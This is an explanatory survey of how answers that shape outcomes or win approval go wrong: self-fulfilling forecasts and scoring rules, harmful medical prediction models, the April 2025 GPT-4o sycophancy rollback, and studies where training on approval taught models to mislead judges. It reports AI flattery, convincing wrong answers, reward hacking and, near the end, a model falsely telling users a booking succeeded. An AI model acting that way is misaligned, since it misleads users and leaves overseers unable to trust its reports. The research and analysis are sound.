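In "The Sentiment of Rationality," James had described something close to a counterfactual oracle while criticizing the moral view that the good is whatever is going to prevail. He argued that a man whose own conduct affects what prevails can't use this rule to decide what to do unless he forecasts the course society would take "but for him" and then follows it. James thought that if everyone did so, each would wait for the rest and nothing would happen. The two oracles have a different problem, since each waits for the other and the forecast moves anyway.

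### Scores that favor predictable outcomes

An answerer rewarded only for accuracy has no stake in the climber's survival or the company's profit, but it can still have a reason to influence them, because its score depends on how predictable the outcome is. An honest forecast of 0.5 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, while an honest forecast of 0.9 has one of 0.09. A weather forecaster can't make the weather more predictable, but an answerer whose forecasts change the outcome can improve its score by making the outcome more certain.

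Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule that treats the outcomes alike has this feature. The climber's case shows how bad the result can be. His real chance is again 0.2 + 0.6*q*.

| What the climber hears | His real chance | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

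The only accurate answer gets the worst possible score. "Certain" and "no chance" tie for the best score in the table, although six more climbers in ten die when told "no chance" than when told "certain." Training an answerer to minimize this penalty would therefore not favor the answer that saves those climbers.

When two answers are accurate, the Brier score likewise doesn't measure which one helps the climber. If those answers are 0.2 and 0.9, the expected penalties are 0.16 and 0.09, so the answer that helps him happens to have the lower penalty. If they were 0.1 and 0.8, the penalties would be 0.09 and 0.16, and the answerer would score best by telling him that he had one chance in ten.

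This is awkward for philosophers who hold that accuracy is the fundamental good that beliefs can have. If the climber's only aim is an accurate belief, the table seems to advise him to be certain of something, no matter what. Konek and Levinstein report in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that Hilary Greaves is among those who have challenged the accuracy-first view. Some of her examples involve people who knowingly adopt incorrect beliefs.

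Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case in which only one forecast is accurate and some inaccurate forecast scores better. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it is a forecast of complete certainty. The errors can be small. If the climber's real chance were 0.42 + 0.3*q*, the accurate answer would be 0.6, but he would get the best Brier score by answering 0.675, which would make his real chance about 0.62. But in their bank example, the best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, which makes the chance of a run 94.6 percent. That forecast scores better than all three accurate ones, including the 10 percent forecast that would have kept most depositors calm.

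They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. These are toy cases, and they don't show how strongly real forecasts influence events.

Better scoring rules help only in part. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best forecast as close to accurate as one likes, if there is a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome. But these rules make the stakes very uneven. A human expert might win millions of dollars for precision near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents for precision near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast that close to accurate. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion about proper scoring rules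 for yes-or-no forecasts, and proposed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can also audit the expert.

Changing how the answerer learns is more promising. Suppose the developers record what happened after the last forecast, treat that outcome as fixed, and train the answerer to match it. A climber who hears 0.9 has a real chance of 0.74, so the next forecast is 0.74, then 0.644, and so on down to 0.5. The answerer is never rewarded for changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to accurate forecasts. If there are several accurate forecasts, the one the answerer reaches depends on where it started. This training therefore removes the incentive to pick a disastrous forecast but doesn't prevent the answerer from reaching one by accident.

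Ordinary training is more like this procedure than like a search for the best-scoring influence, so the danger may not arise by default. Hudson lists ways it still could. A model might learn to search for forecasts that will score well. Developers or markets might keep the systems with the best records and drop the others, which rewards influence even if no single training step does. A model trained on old records, which its forecasts could not have affected, might also behave unexpectedly once its forecasts can affect outcomes. Rubi and Johannes consider this last case unsettled, because an oracle that ignores its influence fits old records just as well as one that exploits it.

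Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it.

| Forecast risk of death | Extra care? | Real risk of death | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 20% | 0.65 |
| 71% | yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 70% | no | 90% | 0.13 |
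| 20% | no | 90% | 0.58 |

No forecast of the patients' risk of death is accurate, because any number above 70 percent triggers extra care that saves most of them, and without that care most of them die. A forecast of exactly 70 percent scores best for accuracy, because it is the highest number that doesn't trigger the care. If forecasts were rewarded for survival instead, any number above 70 percent would do best. Those forecasts are all false, but they save seven in ten of the patients who would otherwise die.

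The doctors would do better to ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. The true risks are 20 percent with extra care and 90 percent without it, and neither changes when somebody reads the forecasts. But only the forecast for the option the doctors choose can be checked against what happens. A predictor can therefore forecast 90 percent without extra care and 95 percent with it. The doctors withhold the care, the patient has a 90 percent risk as forecast, and nobody finds out that the other number was false.

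Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and score each by how much better it did than the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the doctors toward a more predictable outcome, because that improves its rivals' scores by the same amount, but it does gain by exposing a rival's false forecast. Hudson proves that if the predictors all know the true probabilities and the doctors act on the most favorable forecast for each option, the doctors choose the option they would prefer if they knew the truth. In experiments in a toy environment, training on this relative score improved the forecasts and the decisions, and it could remove manipulative habits that the models had already learned.

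### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

A model's forecasts can do harm in this way even if no one trained it to manipulate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that treats all its patients with end-stage cancer by radiotherapy, which can relieve symptoms but has side effects. To treat fewer people, the hospital decides to keep the therapy for those likely to live longest. Researchers use old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the model predicts lower chances of survival for them and they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

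The usual check on such a model is the AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients. It is the chance that the model rated a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting a tie as half. In an invented example, half the patients have fast-growing tumors, and radiotherapy raises their chance of surviving six months from 20 to 40 percent. The other half have a 60 percent chance with or without it.

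| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumors | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, yet the model ranks patients better than before. This is because withholding the therapy widened the gap between the two groups, making them easier to tell apart. In their own simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

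A calibration check would at least show a change, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20 percent survived. But a helpful model would fail the same check. If doctors give cholesterol drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have heart attacks than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. A hospital that requires a model to stay calibrated could therefore withdraw one that was saving lives.

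Updating the model, a common recommendation, can make matters worse. If researchers retrained it on the hospital's new records, it would predict 20 percent survival for fast-growing tumors. That prediction would now be accurate, and the hospital would have even more reason to withhold the therapy.

Doctors made self-fulfilling forecasts long before they had AI. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patient dies, so the prediction comes true, and if it was mistaken, nobody finds out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that doctors face the same problem even when the patient would have died anyway. The prediction then changed only how the patient died, but the doctors still can't tell this patient from one who would have recovered.

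A fixed rule can also keep a hospital from noticing progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. If a model predicts a lower chance for patients who have had stem-cell transplants, they stop getting ECMO and their survival may fall further. Improvements in the technology might later make them good candidates, but the hospital would have no recent cases from which to learn this.

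*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests a method similar to the counterfactual oracle, in which a model learning from past patients gives less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. As with the oracle, this leaves the model with less data to learn from. The method also has a problem that the profit experiment avoided by hiding answers at random. Doctors don't ignore predictions at random, and the patients they treat despite a poor forecast may be the ones who looked stronger.

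Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the model by its effect on patients, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns some caregivers to use it and others to work without it. Comparing patients before and after the hospital adopts the model is a weaker test, because other treatments may have changed in the meantime. They add that regulators in the United States and Europe, in their guidance on medical AI, seem to plan mostly to monitor predictive performance.

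The trial tests usefulness, measured by the benefit to the patient even though the doctor is the one asking. In the radiotherapy example, it would find ten more deaths per hundred patients on the wards that had the model. It would not show that the model's forecasts were false, and by then the forecasts for untreated patients might be perfectly accurate. The doctors did not know that 40 percent of patients with a fast-growing tumor survive with radiotherapy and 20 percent without it, and a model trained only to predict what usually happens did not have to learn this.

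## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: answers that please

A hospital that tests a model by its effect on patients may wait months for the result, but a chatbot company can learn within seconds whether users like an answer, because they can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath it. In April 2025, OpenAI added those clicks to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

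### How the update got through

OpenAI published a first account of the incident on April 29, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called "relatively thin." In a second account on May 2, it explained how it had trained and tested the update. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers these clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but concedes that they sometimes favor agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check."

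Training follows the weighted total of the rewards, so a weak preference for flattery can suddenly start to matter. Suppose the other rewards favor a frank answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and the clicks favor the flattering one by 1. The frank answer scores 2 points higher overall. If some other change cuts the 3-point lead to half a point, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, even though the clicks carry no more weight than before.

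The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release, although its published rules for model behavior discourage flattery. It chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call." The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

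OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The answers ranged from silly to dangerous. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes praise for virtually any idea and support for delusions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes "You are divine and chosen." *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT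 supplied them. OpenAI admitted that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to testers' impressions, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even small updates. It also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year before. In its first account of the update, OpenAI had said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

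### What a thumbs-up can mean

People can approve of an answer because they mistakenly think it is correct. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a wrong medical answer for this reason would take it back after talking to a doctor. These mistakes matter most when raters are in a hurry or don't know the subject well.

But an approving rating can also record real pleasure. If a man shows the chatbot a poem and it calls him gifted, he enjoys his evening more. Learning later that the poem is bad may spoil the memory, but it doesn't undo the pleasure he had. That pleasure violates the condition that a belief matters only through action, and waiting for the consequences before scoring the answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

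Suppose he wants to rent a stall at a street fair to sell his photographs. The chance that they sell well is 0.2. He gains 10 if they do and loses 5 if they don't. The stakes are the same as the starving walker's, so the stall is worth renting only if the chance of selling well is above 1/3. Praise for the plan feels like +3 to him, and discouragement feels like −1.

| | He hears the truth | He hears that the plan is sound |
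|---|---|---|
| What he does | drops the plan | rents the stall |
| Expected result | 0 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 |
| How the answer feels | −1 | +3 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

The truth is better by 2 if we count only results, but the falsehood is better by 2 if we count everything that happens to him, even though that includes the money he will probably lose.

The same calculation works for any chance *p* of success. Praise brings him 15*p* − 5 + 3 and the truth brings him −1, so he gets more from praise whenever *p* is above 1/15. An answerer trained on his total payoff would therefore recommend plans with a one-in-ten chance of success. An answerer trained on thumbs-up clicks would do worse. He clicks before the fair, when he has only the +3 or the −1 to go on, so even a hopeless plan would get praise.

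The result depends on the numbers. If failing after false praise brings an extra disappointment worth more than 2.5, the truth serves him better, because he has a 0.8 chance of feeling it. Higher stakes also favor the truth. If he stands to gain 100 or lose 50 and praise feels the same as before, false praise is better for him only when his chance of success is between about 0.31 and 0.33. Comfort therefore distorts advice most on small matters and on questions like the one about the dead brother, where the asker has nothing to decide. But praise for a life's ambition probably feels better than praise for a market stall, which would widen the range again.

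### What agreement does to a quarrel

Psychologists and computer scientists have since measured how much people enjoy agreement and what harm it does. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that on 3,027 general requests for advice, 11 models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do nearly 50 percent more often than human advisers did. They then tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. In one example, reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take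 their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable."

In the first experiment on people, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In another, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set up to either endorse or disapprove of their behavior. For publication in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people and told some of them that the reply came from a human.

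| Difference made by endorsement, on scales from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear for real quarrels, about which people presumably had settled opinions. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received an endorsing one. A warm tone made no significant difference to these judgments. Neither did believing that a human wrote the reply, although people said they trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI.

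Participants also rated the endorsing model's replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted it more. In the first experiment and the live chat, they were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Training on those ratings would favor the model that left people less willing to apologize. The person waiting for the apology gives no rating, and the benefit to the asker doesn't include the effect on that person.

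Every model in the experiments took a side, and no group went without a conversation, so it's unclear whether endorsement hardened people's views or disapproval softened them. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often read it as approval. All the participants were in the United States, and the verdicts on who was wrong came from Reddit, though other judges gave similar results.

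Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a comparison without a chatbot, and their results are more encouraging. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or had no chat.

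The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together than they would have without the chat, and they made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent expected the two groups to move apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no average effect on decisions in either direction, so its flattery cancelled the benefit of advice but didn't make people's choices more extreme than they would have been without advice.

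These findings are compatible with those on quarrels. Few people have their self-respect invested in a stock forecast, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect that flattery could do more harm where self-respect is at stake. A chatbot that mostly agrees with a person's forecast may still mention something useful that the person had overlooked. In a quarrel, the thing overlooked is usually the other person's point of view, and Cheng and colleagues found that replies endorsing the user seldom mentioned it.

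Conlon and Schwardmann also found that participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. People apparently prefer an adviser that agrees with them to one that disapproves, but gain nothing from further praise. This may be why some users of the GPT-4o update complained so soon after others had clicked their approval. It also suggests that the photographer's +3 is too high, at least as a measure of what extra praise adds to the praise chatbots already give.

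### Should comfort count?

It would be strange to leave pleasure out of a measure of usefulness to the asker, since a happy evening is part of a person's well-being. Cheng and colleagues cite economists who say that people get some of their welfare directly from their beliefs, especially from thinking of themselves as generous or honorable. If those feelings didn't count, a brutal answer and a gentle one would score the same whenever they led to the same action. In some cases, such as the question about the brother, comfort is the only benefit an answer can bring. Many kind people would tell his sister that he was asleep, and would not think they had wronged her.

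Not everything that makes a model sycophantic puts people off. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports four studies in which raters scored chatbots on several facets of sycophancy. The facet labeled "excitement" was associated with favorable impressions, but the one labeled "obsequiousness" was not. Sycophancy was also linked to perceived empathy, and the paper warns that simply making a model more empathetic won't solve the problem.

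Praise usually pleases people because they take it for a judgment. The photographer is pleased because he thinks the answerer has looked at his plan and found it good. If he learned that every plan with better than one chance in fifteen gets the same answer, most of the +3 would vanish. Participants in the experiments on quarrels often described the endorsing model as "objective," "fair" or "honest." Their pleasure was real, but it rested on a mistake about where the endorsement came from. James's automatic sweetheart raises the same problem, since her kindness matters to the man mainly as a sign of what she feels.

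It also matters what the asker would agree to beforehand. Going by the table, the photographer should prefer an adviser that flatters him into renting stalls. If he would reject that adviser after hearing an honest description of it, the table omits something he cares about, such as making his own decisions knowing the facts. If he would accept it, he can say that he wants encouragement, and the answerer can then tell him which photographs are good and wish him luck without misstating his chances. Likewise, a woman who would rather not hear about her brother's last hours can say so.

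Comfort is therefore part of the asker's payoff, and critics of useful falsehoods shouldn't deny it. It is still a bad training reward, because false praise is the easiest way for an answerer to produce it. True answers can comfort too. In the example, a truthful reply that felt better than +1 would have a higher payoff than the flattery, and a reply that steered him to a cheaper stall with better odds might feel that good. Developers could reward comfort safely if they first ruled out false answers, though an answerer could still flatter by choosing which true remarks to make.

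James gave up the comforting Absolute because it clashed with his other beliefs. The photographer's belief in his plan will clash in a similar way on the day of the fair, but the sister's belief probably never will.

### Training a model to be warm

A developer could hope to comfort users through tone alone, without changing the facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether that works in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and the facts unchanged. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

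The models became warmer and less accurate. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 percent on four sets of questions with checkable answers.

| Questions about | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The average rise was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief, such as by asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London. The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is well above the averages for plain questions. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the three researchers work, gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a myth, but a warm one began to explain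 how interesting the idea was.

Several checks support the view that warmth was responsible. Three of the models were trained the same way on replies rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not become worse at everything. Instructing an ordinary model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

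The models in this experiment learned from examples of friendly text, not from users' thumbs-up ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and candor are often at odds in the human writing such models are trained on, so a model that learns one loses some of the other. They don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will make it less candid. Training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a good therapist's, might avoid the problem. The companies behind the leading chatbots may also use more careful methods than the researchers did.

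*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) casts further doubt on the idea that ratings are the main source of sycophancy. The researchers studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, adopted the user's stated opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice. Models that had learned from written examples, but had not yet been trained on people's preferences, already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

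This doesn't rule out the thumbs-up button as a cause. The open models learned from fixed collections of paired answers, whereas OpenAI used clicks from its own users. OpenAI reported that the clicks amplified a tendency that other rewards had been restraining. The two explanations are compatible, since a model picks up the habit of agreeing from human text and from examples chosen by developers, and a reward for approval then does nothing to discourage it.

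### Has sycophancy fallen?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported the clearest improvement. Its study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked these for excessive praise and failures to push back. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent where the user had objected to something Claude said and 9 percent where the user had not.

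The researchers then wrote practice scenarios for training, based on the ways people push back about relationships. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. The test was made harder by having the new model continue conversations in which an older one had already given in. But a new model also tends to look better on conversations chosen because older models failed in them than it would on a fresh sample. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because so much changes between versions. In its assessment of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, and tracks the opposite fault, which it calls "wet blanket" responses.

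Comparisons across companies show less progress. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend among models released since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, found a low average level of sycophancy over 8,830 scored answers. Sycophantic answers also tended to be less truthful, but one automatic judge gave both scores at once, and 94 percent of the answers got the top truthfulness score. The link may therefore reflect the judge's scoring as much as the models' behavior.

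The tests also measure different things. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the test that checks whether models abandon correct answers, points out that such tests fix the wording of the user's objection and the number of turns as if these choices didn't matter. It cites research in which phrasing a claim as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured sycophancy, and other work warning that researchers rarely check their automatic judges against human opinion. So although a company can show on its own test that its new model flatters people less than its old one, as Anthropic has, the evidence does not yet show that sycophancy has fallen across the industry.

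## Convincing wrong answers: models trained on the approval of hurried judges

The photographer who clicks thumbs-up under praise for his plan may do so only because he enjoys the praise. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired judges who had no stake in the answers, and paid those who checked reading answers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. After the researchers trained language models to win approval, the judges still accepted far more wrong answers than before.

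### The experiment

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of answers. Developers use those ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which then scores answers during training.

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks whose right answers they could establish independently. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

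Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading task. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from a model before or after its training.

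The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs. One used a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because judges in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program.

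| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that judges accepted | Judges' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. With the specific reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading answers before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

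The trained models defended their wrong answers better. On a question about the effects of moving money to open-access journals, which are free to read, the model gave a loose argument for the wrong answer before training. After training, it supported the same answer with invented statistics, and a judge who accepted the answer cited them as a reason. In other cases the trained model picked out parts of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, or gave a smooth argument with a subtle mistake about cause and effect. The untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice.

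The trained model's programs were harder to read, so judges gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote, though it passed only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. The models' answers were then correct more often and misled the judges much less often, while approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the judges often said they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded the models for explaining themselves well.

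### What approval rewards

Someone who needs an answer benefits when it is right, but this kind of training rewards a model when a judge thinks its answer is right. The training therefore measures an answer's benefit by opinion, which breaks the condition that benefit be measured by results.

Suppose judges approve 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, and half of a model's answers are right. The judges then approve 65 percent of its answers. The table shows some ways the model could raise that rate.

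| | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| More answers are right | 55% | 90% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Wrong answers are more convincing | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| All answers are right | 100% | 90% | – | 90% |
| All wrong answers convince | 50% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

Becoming more convincing raises a model's approval four times as much as becoming more accurate does, though it also leads judges to accept 30 wrong answers in every hundred, up from 20. In the extreme case, a model that is wrong half the time but always convincing when wrong gets more approval than a model that is never wrong, because judges reject some right answers.

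If *c* is the share of answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that judges approve and *f* the share of wrong answers they approve, the approval rate is *ch* + (1 − *c*)*f*. Raising *c* by one point adds *h* − *f* of a point, and raising *f* by one point adds 1 − *c* of a point. At the start, both gains are half a point, so training will favor whichever share is easier to raise, and on a hard question a better argument is often easier to find than the right answer.

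The process also reinforces itself, because correctness gains the model less approval as more wrong answers pass. Once 60 percent of wrong answers pass, an extra point of correctness adds only 0.3 of a point to approval, and if 90 percent passed it would add nothing. This can happen without the model aiming to deceive anyone. Some of its wrong answers happen to get past the judges, and training makes answers like those more common.

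### How ordinary was the training?

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a product of standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training was far from standard. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could score only how good an argument sounded. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from it.

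In the example's terms, the model had almost no way to raise *c*, so it could gain more approval only by raising *f*. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, because about a third of its problem descriptions were cut off.

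Wen and colleagues have defended the missing information as realistic, since hurried people can't check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but the people in their study had the passage, and developers would normally try to give a model the text it must answer questions about.

Even if the criticism is right, the judges did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, which had not been instructed to mislead anyone. But the criticism does undermine the idea that ordinary training usually has this effect, or one this large. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human judges, so the size of the effect under better conditions is unknown. Their result still fits the formula, because a model that can easily find the right answer will learn to find it, and the pressure to persuade is strongest where it can't.

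### Stronger models and artificial judges

Two experiments from 2026 avoid the cut passages, but they replace the hurried people with AI judges. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution's answer was correct, and its verdict was the reward. The researchers knew the real answers but used them only to track accuracy. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73 percent and then fell, while the reward kept rising. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77 percent.

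In most real uses, developers have no list of right answers and see only the rising reward. They wouldn't know when to stop.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a much wider gap with smaller models. A model answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that kept it from working through them, judged its own answers, and then trained on those verdicts. The share it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was right stayed near 20 percent. Other companies' models accepted the same mistakes. Even when three judges had to agree, they accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. Adding judges helped little because they all responded to how plausible an answer looked.

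Zhou's analysis uses the same formula for approval to show that the gap between approval and correctness can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In the earlier example, if 90 percent of answers were already right, making wrong answers more convincing would lift approval from 85 to 87 percent, while raising correctness by five points would lift it to 87.5. Zhou found the same pattern in practice, where no such gap opened up on a test of common misconceptions that the model already got 89 percent right. Better models are therefore safer on questions they already answer well, but developers keep training them on harder ones.

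Zhou also found that the judge accepted only about 1 percent of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, compared with 72 percent when it was just told to work the problem out again. A judge who commits first accepts a wrong answer only if it has independently made the same mistake, so it can't be fooled more often than it would be wrong by itself. This works well for grade-school mathematics, but it offers little protection on questions the judge can't answer, which are the ones where people most need a more capable answerer.

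### Users who can be manipulated

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than hired raters, has produced misleading models in real products. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped study this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

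In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned instead to talk users out of making the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

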